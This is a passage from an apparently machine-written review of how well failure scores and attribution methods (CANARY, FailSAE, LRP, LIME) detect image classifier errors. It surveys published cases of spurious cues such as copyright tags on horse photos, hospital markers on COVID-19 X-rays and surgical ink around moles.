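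To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues removed every photograph that either of their two ResNet-50 networks classified correctly, which probably explains much of the difference. Confidence usually has a high AUROC because a test set contains many easy images that the classifier gets right with high confidence. This filter removes nearly all of them. The few remaining images that another ResNet-50 gets right are probably close calls, so its confidence in them is about as low as its confidence in many errors.

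The pattern across classifiers fits this explanation. The AUROC is lowest for the ResNet-50, which has the same design as the networks used for filtering, and higher for the other four. But those four are also stronger models, and their results are still far below those on ObjectNet. Classifiers share many weaknesses, so the filter probably removed images that are easy for the other four too. The photographs may also be unusually likely to cause confident errors. Calculating the AUROC on all the downloaded photographs, before any filtering, would be a direct way to separate these effects.

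A figure of 0.55 is therefore a poor estimate of how well confidence would work in an ordinary application, but it does show that confidence is little help in sorting images that are all hard for the classifier. CANARY hardly changes this, with gains of 0.002 to 0.016. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect a confident error whose features are typical of the wrong category.

Wrong labels make the figures for ordinary images harder to interpret. Guo found them on 28% of the validation images that a ResNet-50 appears to misclassify. If the network were right about all of those images, and as confident as in its other correct answers, even a perfect failure score would have an AUROC of only 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.86. The 0.88 in the table is slightly higher, so the network is probably wrong or less confident about some of these images. Still, wrong labels could lower a new failure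 score's AUROC when it correctly rates an answer as reliable.

### When the mix of images changes

A score can be better than another on every kind of image and still be worse on a mixture of them. The reason is that the AUROC also compares errors on one kind of image with right answers on another. Suppose a classifier gets half of its clear photographs and half of its blurred ones wrong, and two detectors, A and B, score the answers. Detector A gives these failure scores:

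| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clear photographs | 1 | 2 |
| Blurred photographs | 5 | 6 |

Within each kind of photograph, A ranks every error above every right answer, so its AUROC is 1. In an equal mixture, however, it ranks right answers on blurred photographs above errors on clear ones. This affects a quarter of all pairs of an error and a right answer, so its AUROC falls to 0.75. If detector B has an AUROC of 0.80 within each kind and between them, it scores lower than A on each kind but higher on the mixture. When 90% of the photographs are clear, A scores higher again, with an AUROC of 0.91.

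Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) prove in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* that one detector can beat another in every group, and in every mixture that leaves out at least one group, yet lose when all the groups are mixed. This cannot happen if each detector's scores have the same overall distribution in every group, but A's scores do not.

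They then tested how often reversals happen with real scores, using a ResNet-50, 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 15 types of corruption. They compared four scores based on the classifier's output, including softmax confidence. Six pairs of scores at three levels of severity gave 18 comparisons. They looked for which scores did better on one part of the photographs and checked those results on another.

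With the corruptions grouped into four families, the same score won in every family in 15 of the 18 comparisons. All 15 winners also won on every possible mixture of the families in the second set of photographs. With the 15 corruption types as separate groups, the same score won in every group in 14 comparisons. The check confirmed ten of these winners for all mixtures, left three undecided, and found one reversal of at least 0.05.

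Rankings of these scores therefore seem fairly stable, though the study tested only one classifier and included no natural variation, such as cows in different settings. In a similar test with a language model's answers, one method beat the other on all four tasks in 239 comparisons, but 66 of those rankings reversed for some mixture of the tasks. After the researchers adjusted the scores to have similar distributions on every task, none of them reversed.

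This also limits what a developer can conclude from CANARY's wins. Shin and Kim counted them separately for each condition, but a deployed system would receive a mixture of conditions. A large reversal seems unlikely because CANARY's score is mostly confidence, but their count does not rule it out.

### Predicting failures with a sparse autoencoder

CANARY uses internal activity without making it readable. FailSAE (Ma, Liu and Zhu, September 2026) instead uses the features of a sparse autoencoder. FailSAE monitors CLIP, a classifier that assigns a picture to the category whose name fits it best.

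The autoencoder converts the activity of CLIP's second-to-last layer into 49,152 features. FailSAE averages each feature over all parts of the image and keeps the 300 largest averages. A small network then uses these values to predict whether CLIP's answer is right or is an error on an ordinary, corrupted or attacked image. Ma and colleagues first train the autoencoder on its own, then the small network, and finally both together on examples of CLIP's failures. The last stage changes the features to make them better predictors of errors.

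On ImageNet, FailSAE distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.78 for the best rival method. Without the last stage of training, it reached only 0.70, so the features of an ordinary autoencoder would have been much less useful. Its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.75 for three other models like CLIP.

These results do not show whether FailSAE beats softmax confidence on natural errors, because Ma and colleagues did not include plain confidence in the comparison. Their AUROC also pools ordinary errors with errors on corrupted and attacked images, where detecting the alteration may be enough to flag the failure. A network that detects traces of an attack can therefore score well without being any better at flagging an ordinary photo of a cow that CLIP mistakes for a boat. The figure of 0.81 is also not comparable with the 0.88 for ResNet-50, because the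 classifiers and images differ. A fair test would score FailSAE and confidence on the same unaltered images, and those in Ma and colleagues' test set would be enough.

### Whether a flag explains the error

A low confidence value does not explain an error. CANARY's distance shows only that the image differs from correctly recognised images of the predicted category, in directions that have no names. Shin and Kim found that categories with more varied residuals tend to have higher error rates, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.64. A developer could use this to choose which categories to examine, but a held-out test set gives each category's error rate directly.

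Ma and colleagues compare which features are active when CLIP is right and when it is wrong. Among the 1,000 features most often active for right answers, 703 responded mainly to particular categories. For errors on ordinary images, 586 did, and the rest responded to many categories or to a picture's style. CLIP may therefore have detected less distinctive evidence in the pictures it got wrong. But these counts summarize many images and do not identify the cause of any one error. The comparison could also easily miss a spurious cue. A feature for snow would count as "ambiguous" because snow appears with many categories, even if it caused a particular mistake.

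Many of the features are also hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues inspected the 2,458 features with the highest average activity and found a clear concept tied to a category in only 627 of them (25.5%). The share was lower, at 18.6%, for an autoencoder without the failure training.

They also show that changing the features can correct an error. CLIP had classified a truck as an automobile, and switching off features associated with automobiles changed its answer to "truck". However, removing the evidence for an answer tends to change it whether it was right or wrong, so this does not reveal why CLIP made the mistake. A more systematic result concerns errors caused by patches that an attacker had added to ImageNet pictures. The program corrected 81.2% of these errors by covering one area at a time and monitoring the predicted risk of failure. Unlike these patches, many natural errors have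 no single area that a program could cover to remove the cause.

ORCA, one of the rival methods in the comparison, is easier to read because it bases its score on concepts that people listed in advance. Its AUROC was about 0.85 on the ten categories of CIFAR-10 but only about 0.60 on ImageNet. The drop suggests that a short list of named concepts covers the causes of error poorly when there are many categories, although a better list might help.

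Failure scores can still help people search for explanations by reducing the number of images they have to label. In the example with 50 errors in 1,000 images, a developer with unlabelled photographs from a deployed system could check the 230 flagged ones and find 40 of the errors. The developer could then use those errors to form a description to test on new photographs. But they would mostly be errors on images that the classifier had classified with low confidence. If it classifies cows on beaches as boats with high confidence, many of those photographs would not be flagged.

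## Case reports of defects found in working classifiers

A failure score can flag an image without showing what the classifier did wrong. People who argue that transparency methods can show this often cite a few real cases in which someone found a classifier relying on something it should have ignored. The strength of this evidence depends on what first raised suspicion, what confirmed the defect, and whether the defect caused errors on unaltered images. An attribution map that prompted the investigation is much better evidence for transparency methods than one that illustrates a known defect.

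### The copyright tag on horse photographs

The best-known case is a classifier that recognised some horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) first reported it. The paper compared a neural network with an older classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 categories. The older classifier used Fisher vectors, which summarise small patches of texture across the picture, and fed the summary into a weighted sum. The two did almost equally well on horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of horses above other pictures, was 81.6% for the network and 80.45% for the older classifier.

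Bach and colleagues made attribution maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a category's score back through the classifier's calculation and divides it at each step among the inputs that contributed to it. For one photograph of a horse, the map for a neural network marked the animal, while the map for an older classifier marked almost only the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright tag.

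*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that about a fifth of the benchmark's horse pictures have such a tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" prediction but hardly affected the network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

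An explanation prompted this investigation, and the edits confirmed what it suggested. Test accuracy had not revealed the problem, because the test pictures had the same tags as the training pictures. There is much less evidence of errors on real images. The Ferrari with a tag is a composite, and Lapuschkin and colleagues predict that the classifier would miss horses in the real world but do not measure how often. The classifier's average precision was 80%, though only a fifth of the horses were tagged, so it must have recognised many of the others in some other way. When the researchers grouped its maps with SpRAy, the clustering method described earlier, one group showed horses with riders and another showed the hurdles of riding competitions.

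The same classifier recognised boats largely by the water below them. It classified a photograph of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane". This failure occurred naturally and was of the kind the maps had suggested, but it involved only one photograph.

SpRAy also found a defect in the neural network. The network accepts only square pictures, so a program pads the borders of the others. For aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had already looked through maps for all 20 categories without noticing this. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirms the defect but does not measure how many aeroplanes the network would miss.

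### Watermarks that maps mark regardless

In the horse case, the researchers inferred that the classifier relied on the tag because the tag appeared bright on a map. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this inference with photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs. They trained one set of networks on pictures with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. They trained a second set with the watermark on half of each, so that it gave no information about the animal, and a third set with no watermark.

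The first set of networks relied on the watermark. Their AUROC for telling dogs from cats was 0.92 on pictures with the same pattern of watermarks as in training, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Yet the maps hardly distinguished these networks from those for which the watermark was uninformative. With all five attribution methods, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance, however the network had been trained. The area received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. Whether a test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance. Whether the watermark had been informative in training or equally common on both animals explained only 2% to 3%.

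Another test suggests that some of the methods respond mainly to the numbers that encode the pixels. Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding, giving dark pixels high values and bright pixels low values without changing the picture. Two of the methods, including a version of LRP, then gave the bright watermark less importance than the same area of a picture without a watermark.

Clark and colleagues conclude that earlier success stories should be re-examined, and they single out the horse case. That case is better supported than most, because the edits established the classifier's reliance on the tag without any map. Bach and colleagues also had maps of the same photograph from two classifiers, and only one map marked the tag. The comparison is imperfect, since the classifiers were of very different kinds and the researchers did not always use the same version of LRP for both. Heavy reliance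 on a cue may also be easier to see than the moderate reliance in the cat and dog networks, which still reached an AUROC of 0.86 on pictures with no watermark. But a map that highlights the tag is not enough to diagnose a defect.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

Another famous example, a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, had a defect that was planted on purpose. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin built it for their 2016 paper introducing LIME, a method that hides random parts of a picture and fits a simple formula to the classifier's responses. They trained it on 20 photographs picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. People often wrongly cite the case as a fault that LIME uncovered in a working model.

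The experiment tested whether people would notice the defect. Twenty-seven students with some training in machine learning saw ten predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Before seeing any explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue and ten trusted the model. After they saw LIME's explanations, 25 mentioned snow and three trusted the model. The explanations evidently helped, but nearly half of the students had already thought of snow from the predictions alone.

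LIME can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) altered photographs slightly to make a network misclassify them, then asked people whether the network's answer was relevant to the picture. People agreed with 22% of the answers when they saw the whole picture, and with 31% when they saw only the parts that LIME had marked as important. Stock and Cisse regard this as a benefit, because the marked parts sometimes show an object that fits the answer. In other pictures, the answer looked plausible only because the rest of the scene was missing, which can make errors harder to catch.

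### COVID-19 detectors and hospital markers

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such networks relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease. In some of the collections used for training, the X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19 came from different sources. Anything that identified the source, such as a text marker at the edge of the film or the patient's position, therefore helped predict the diagnosis. Relying on these cues also improves accuracy on a held-out test set from the same collection.

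In the case of classifiers that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, often cited as a success for explanations, a test on new data came first. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, researchers built a model representative of dozens of studies, trained hundreds of variants and tested them on new datasets. They looked for shortcuts after performance had dropped. Explanations then suggested which features were responsible, which the external test could not do. They do not establish how much of the drop those features caused, because a new hospital also has different patients and equipment.

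The errors were real, since the new X-rays were unaltered, but they may never have harmed a patient. According to the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the researchers worked, several hospitals were using one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, but possibly only for research. One of the researchers assumed that such models were rarely or never used clinically, because doctors usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

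### Hip fractures and matched patients

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) found a defect in a hip-fracture detector without needing an attribution map. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, they trained networks on 17,587 X-rays to predict fractures, five patient traits and 14 variables about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner model. The networks could predict all 20 to some extent, and identified the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00.

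A network can identify the scanner from an X-ray, but a fracture detector may not use that information. To test whether it does, the researchers changed the mix of patients in the test set. The network detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78 on an ordinary test set. This fell to 0.67 when patients with and without fractures had similar traits, such as age, and to 0.52, hardly better than guessing, when the hospital variables were similar too.

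The X-rays were unaltered, so this is strong evidence of naturally occurring failures, and it came from held-out testing alone. The test required a detailed record of each patient and scan, which most image collections lack. The defect involves both the patient's age and the scanner model. Age is a risk factor for hip fractures, but the doctor already knows it, so a network that merely estimates it from the X-ray adds little. The scanner model has no bearing on whether a bone is broken.

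### Surgical ink around moles

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues tested whether these markings affected a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. They used pictures of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, with and without ink.

The classifier correctly recognised 84.1% of the benign moles in pictures without markings and 45.8% in pictures with them, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58. It missed one melanoma without markings and none with them, so accuracy on melanomas alone would have suggested an improvement. When the researchers cropped the pictures to remove the surroundings, the classifier recognised 97.2% of the benign moles. This is better than for the unmarked pictures, so something around the moles other than the ink may also have misled it.

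Ink used to mark skin is the clearest medical example of a named cue that causes many errors. The researchers suspected the ink and confirmed its effect by comparing marked and unmarked moles. They also made attribution maps, which seemed to implicate the ink. Given the results of Clark and colleagues, the maps alone would have been weak evidence, because a violet line on skin is easy to see whether or not a classifier relies on it. The number of false alarms in a clinic would depend on how often doctors photograph moles after marking them.

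Anders, Weber and colleagues looked for such artefacts more systematically, in a collection of face images, a collection of skin lesion images and ImageNet. They also proposed stopping a network from using an artefact by training it further or by adding layers.

### Basketball players, street lamps and bird feeders

Audits of ImageNet have found ordinary classifiers relying on spurious cues. Stock and Cisse first asked people to check the apparent errors of a ResNet-101. The error rate fell from 22.7% to 9.5% when they counted an answer as correct if at least four out of five people thought it relevant to the picture. This standard is lenient, since "wing" is relevant to a picture labelled "airliner", but the result supports the later findings about ImageNet's labels.

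They then looked for biases by measuring how easily an adversarial attack could change the network's answer. They called a picture a "prototype" if the answer was still correct after ten steps of the attack, and a "criticism" if one step changed it. Black people appeared in 53% of the training pictures for "basketball", and white people in 55%. But 78% of the prototypes they inspected included a Black person, compared with about 20% of the criticisms.

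After sorted pictures pointed them to a possible bias in how a network used the label "basketball", researchers found pairs of similar photographs on the web that differed mainly in the skin colour of the people. The network classified every picture with a Black person as "basketball" and gave the others different labels. It also often classified photographs of street lamps against a blue sky as traffic lights. These are naturally occurring failures. Because the researchers chose the photographs themselves and did not estimate an error rate, the examples show that the bias exists but not how common such errors are.

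In 2023, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues assembled Spurious ImageNet, a collection of real photographs that classifiers assign to a category even though the object is absent. They first searched a network's internal features for ones that raise a category's score but seem to respond to something other than the object, and people inspected the results. They then collected photographs that contained the cue but not the object. For example, classifiers labelled photographs of bird feeders without a bird as "hummingbird". The collection covers 100 categories.

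This case comes closest to what people hope transparency methods can do, because it leads from a network's internals to a cue that people can name, and then to errors on unaltered photographs. But the researchers chose photographs that cause the error, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often the error happens in use. Also, a picture of an empty feeder may show nothing on ImageNet's list, in which case any answer would be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues had already noticed the same association without looking inside the network, while going through misclassified photographs for ImageNet-A.

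The problem persists in newer models that answer questions about pictures. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to list objects that often appear with a given object, and an object detector to find real photographs with and without these cues. It then tested five models, including Qwen3.5 from 2026, by asking whether the original object was in the picture. On the 100 categories from Spurious ImageNet, the models recognised the object 7 to 18 percentage points less often when the cue was missing. When the object was absent, they wrongly reported it in 5% to 19% of pictures with the cue and in less than 2% of those without it. Telling models which cue to watch out for made no meaningful difference.

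SpurLens does not examine a model's internals, so its successes are evidence for testing with well-chosen photographs. The gaps it reports are probably somewhat too large, because each is the largest among up to 32 candidate cues for a category. With 50 pictures in each group and 90% accuracy, chance alone produces gaps with a standard error of about 6 points, and picking the largest exaggerates the effect. However, Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline and found that chance does not explain them.

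### Seals, ice and boats

In *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis*, Bent, Houliston and colleagues (2026) trained two programs to detect harbour seals in 1,974 drone photographs from one site in Alaska.

One program mistook a patch of dark ice for a seal. An attribution map highlighted the patch's curved outline, which resembles a seal's body, and the researchers suggest collecting more pictures of dark ice. The suggestion is sensible, but the map contributed little to it, because the researchers already knew about the error when they made the map and anyone looking at the photograph could see that the ice was dark and shaped like a seal.

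Bent and colleagues also used an image generator to replace seals in the photographs with either ice or a boat, then ran the second program on the edited images. When ice replaced a seal, the program no longer detected a seal there, so it was not relying on the surroundings alone. It mistook one of the boats for a seal. Bent and colleagues recommend adding boats to the training data, though a real photograph of a boat would be needed to confirm that the error occurs naturally. They show individual examples but do not count how often each kind of error occurs.

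### What came first in each case

The table leaves out the wolves and huskies, since that defect was planted.

| Case | What first raised suspicion | What confirmed the defect | Errors on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag on horses | Attribution map | Removing and adding the tag | Predicted, not counted |
| Padding around aeroplanes | Clusters of attribution maps | Changing the padding | Not counted |
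| COVID-19 detectors | Poor results on new datasets | The external tests, with explanations to identify cues | Yes, at new hospitals |
| Hip fractures | Knowledge of confounding variables | Test set with matched patients | Yes, AUROC fell to 0.52 |
| Ink around moles | Knowledge of clinical practice | Pictures with and without ink | Yes, 41 more false alarms among 107 moles |
| Basketball players | Pictures sorted by resistance to attack | Pairs of photographs from the web | Yes, a few selected examples |
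| Spurious ImageNet | Internal features | Photographs with the cue but not the object | Yes, selected examples for 100 categories |
| Multimodal models (*SpurLens*) | A language model's suggestions | Photographs with and without the cue | Yes, measured for each cue |
| Ice mistaken for a seal | A labelled error | None needed for the error itself; the map only suggested a reason | Yes, one example |

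Three of the nine investigations started from attribution maps or internal features, and of these only Spurious ImageNet went on to find a large number of errors on real photographs. The three cases with the best measurements (hip fractures, inked moles and multimodal models) all started from information from a person or a language model about what might go wrong. In each, the researchers had enough images with and without the suspected cue to compare results on the two groups directly.

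### Collecting failures from users

None of these investigations began with a user complaint, although users see far more images than any test set contains. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, propose collecting such complaints systematically. In a failure report, a user describes in a sentence how or why a model went wrong, for instance that a face detector missed someone who was outdoors. Developers may be able to find a software bug from one report, but they need many similar reports to tell a systematic weakness in a classifier from an isolated error.

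Cabrera and colleagues built Deblinder, a tool that arranges reports of a classifier's failures by similarity of meaning, so that a developer can spot common themes and form a hypothesis. The developer can then look for similar images or edit an image to see whether the classifier's answer changes. As a test case, the researchers trained a network to detect eyeglasses in photographs of celebrities. It was over 99% accurate, and crowd workers described the pictures it got wrong. Ten AI practitioners who tried Deblinder found consistent weaknesses with supporting evidence, and retraining the network with more pictures of the kinds they had identified improved it.

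The experiment tests whether people can describe errors and whether developers can use the descriptions, but not whether users would notice the errors. Someone at a passport kiosk knows whether they are wearing glasses, but a patient cannot tell that a network has misread an X-ray. Cabrera and colleagues therefore limit the approach to tasks where users understand the input and see the model's output. Reports also omit how many images the model got right, so a developer still has to check whether a common complaint reflects a high error rate or just a common situation.

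Case reports are valuable because they can reveal failures missing from the test set, including errors the classifier makes with high confidence. Cabrera and colleagues describe an earlier project, *Beat the Machine*, which asked people to find web pages that a hate-speech detector would get wrong. People quickly found pages that it misclassified with very high confidence. A system that flags only doubtful answers would have let these errors through.

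### Searches that found nothing

A published case shows that a method can find a defect, but not how often it does. Suppose 100 teams inspect attribution maps of their classifiers and five find a real defect. If all five publish but only one of the other 95 does, readers will see five successes in six searches, although the method worked for one team in 20. Nobody knows the true numbers, because a team that finds nothing has little reason to publish.

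An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret, because the classifier may have no serious defect or the method may have missed one. One of the few published figures on unsuccessful searches comes from a systematic audit of ImageNet by Moayeri and colleagues, who combined a network's internal features with human inspection. Hosseini and colleagues point out that the audit found no spurious cues for nearly two thirds of the categories. SpurLens, which starts from a much longer list of candidate cues, was designed partly to fill this gap, so some of those categories probably do have cues that the audit missed.

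Case reports also tend to treat finding a cue as finding a failure. A classifier can rely on a cue and still recognise most objects without it, as the horse classifier did, and as an ordinary ResNet-50 did with purses that had no visible buckle. The cue may also be so common in practice that its absence rarely causes an error. To find out how often relying on a cue causes errors, researchers have to count errors on photographs with and without it, and estimate how often each kind of photograph occurs where people will use the classifier. Winkler and colleagues counted the errors for ink on moles, but most reports include neither the count nor the estimate.

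Case reports also don't show what a simpler search would have found in the same time. Attribution maps led Bach and colleagues to the copyright tag, which had gone unnoticed for years in a widely used benchmark. Someone who spent a day looking through the horse photographs might also have noticed that a fifth of them had a tag in the corner.
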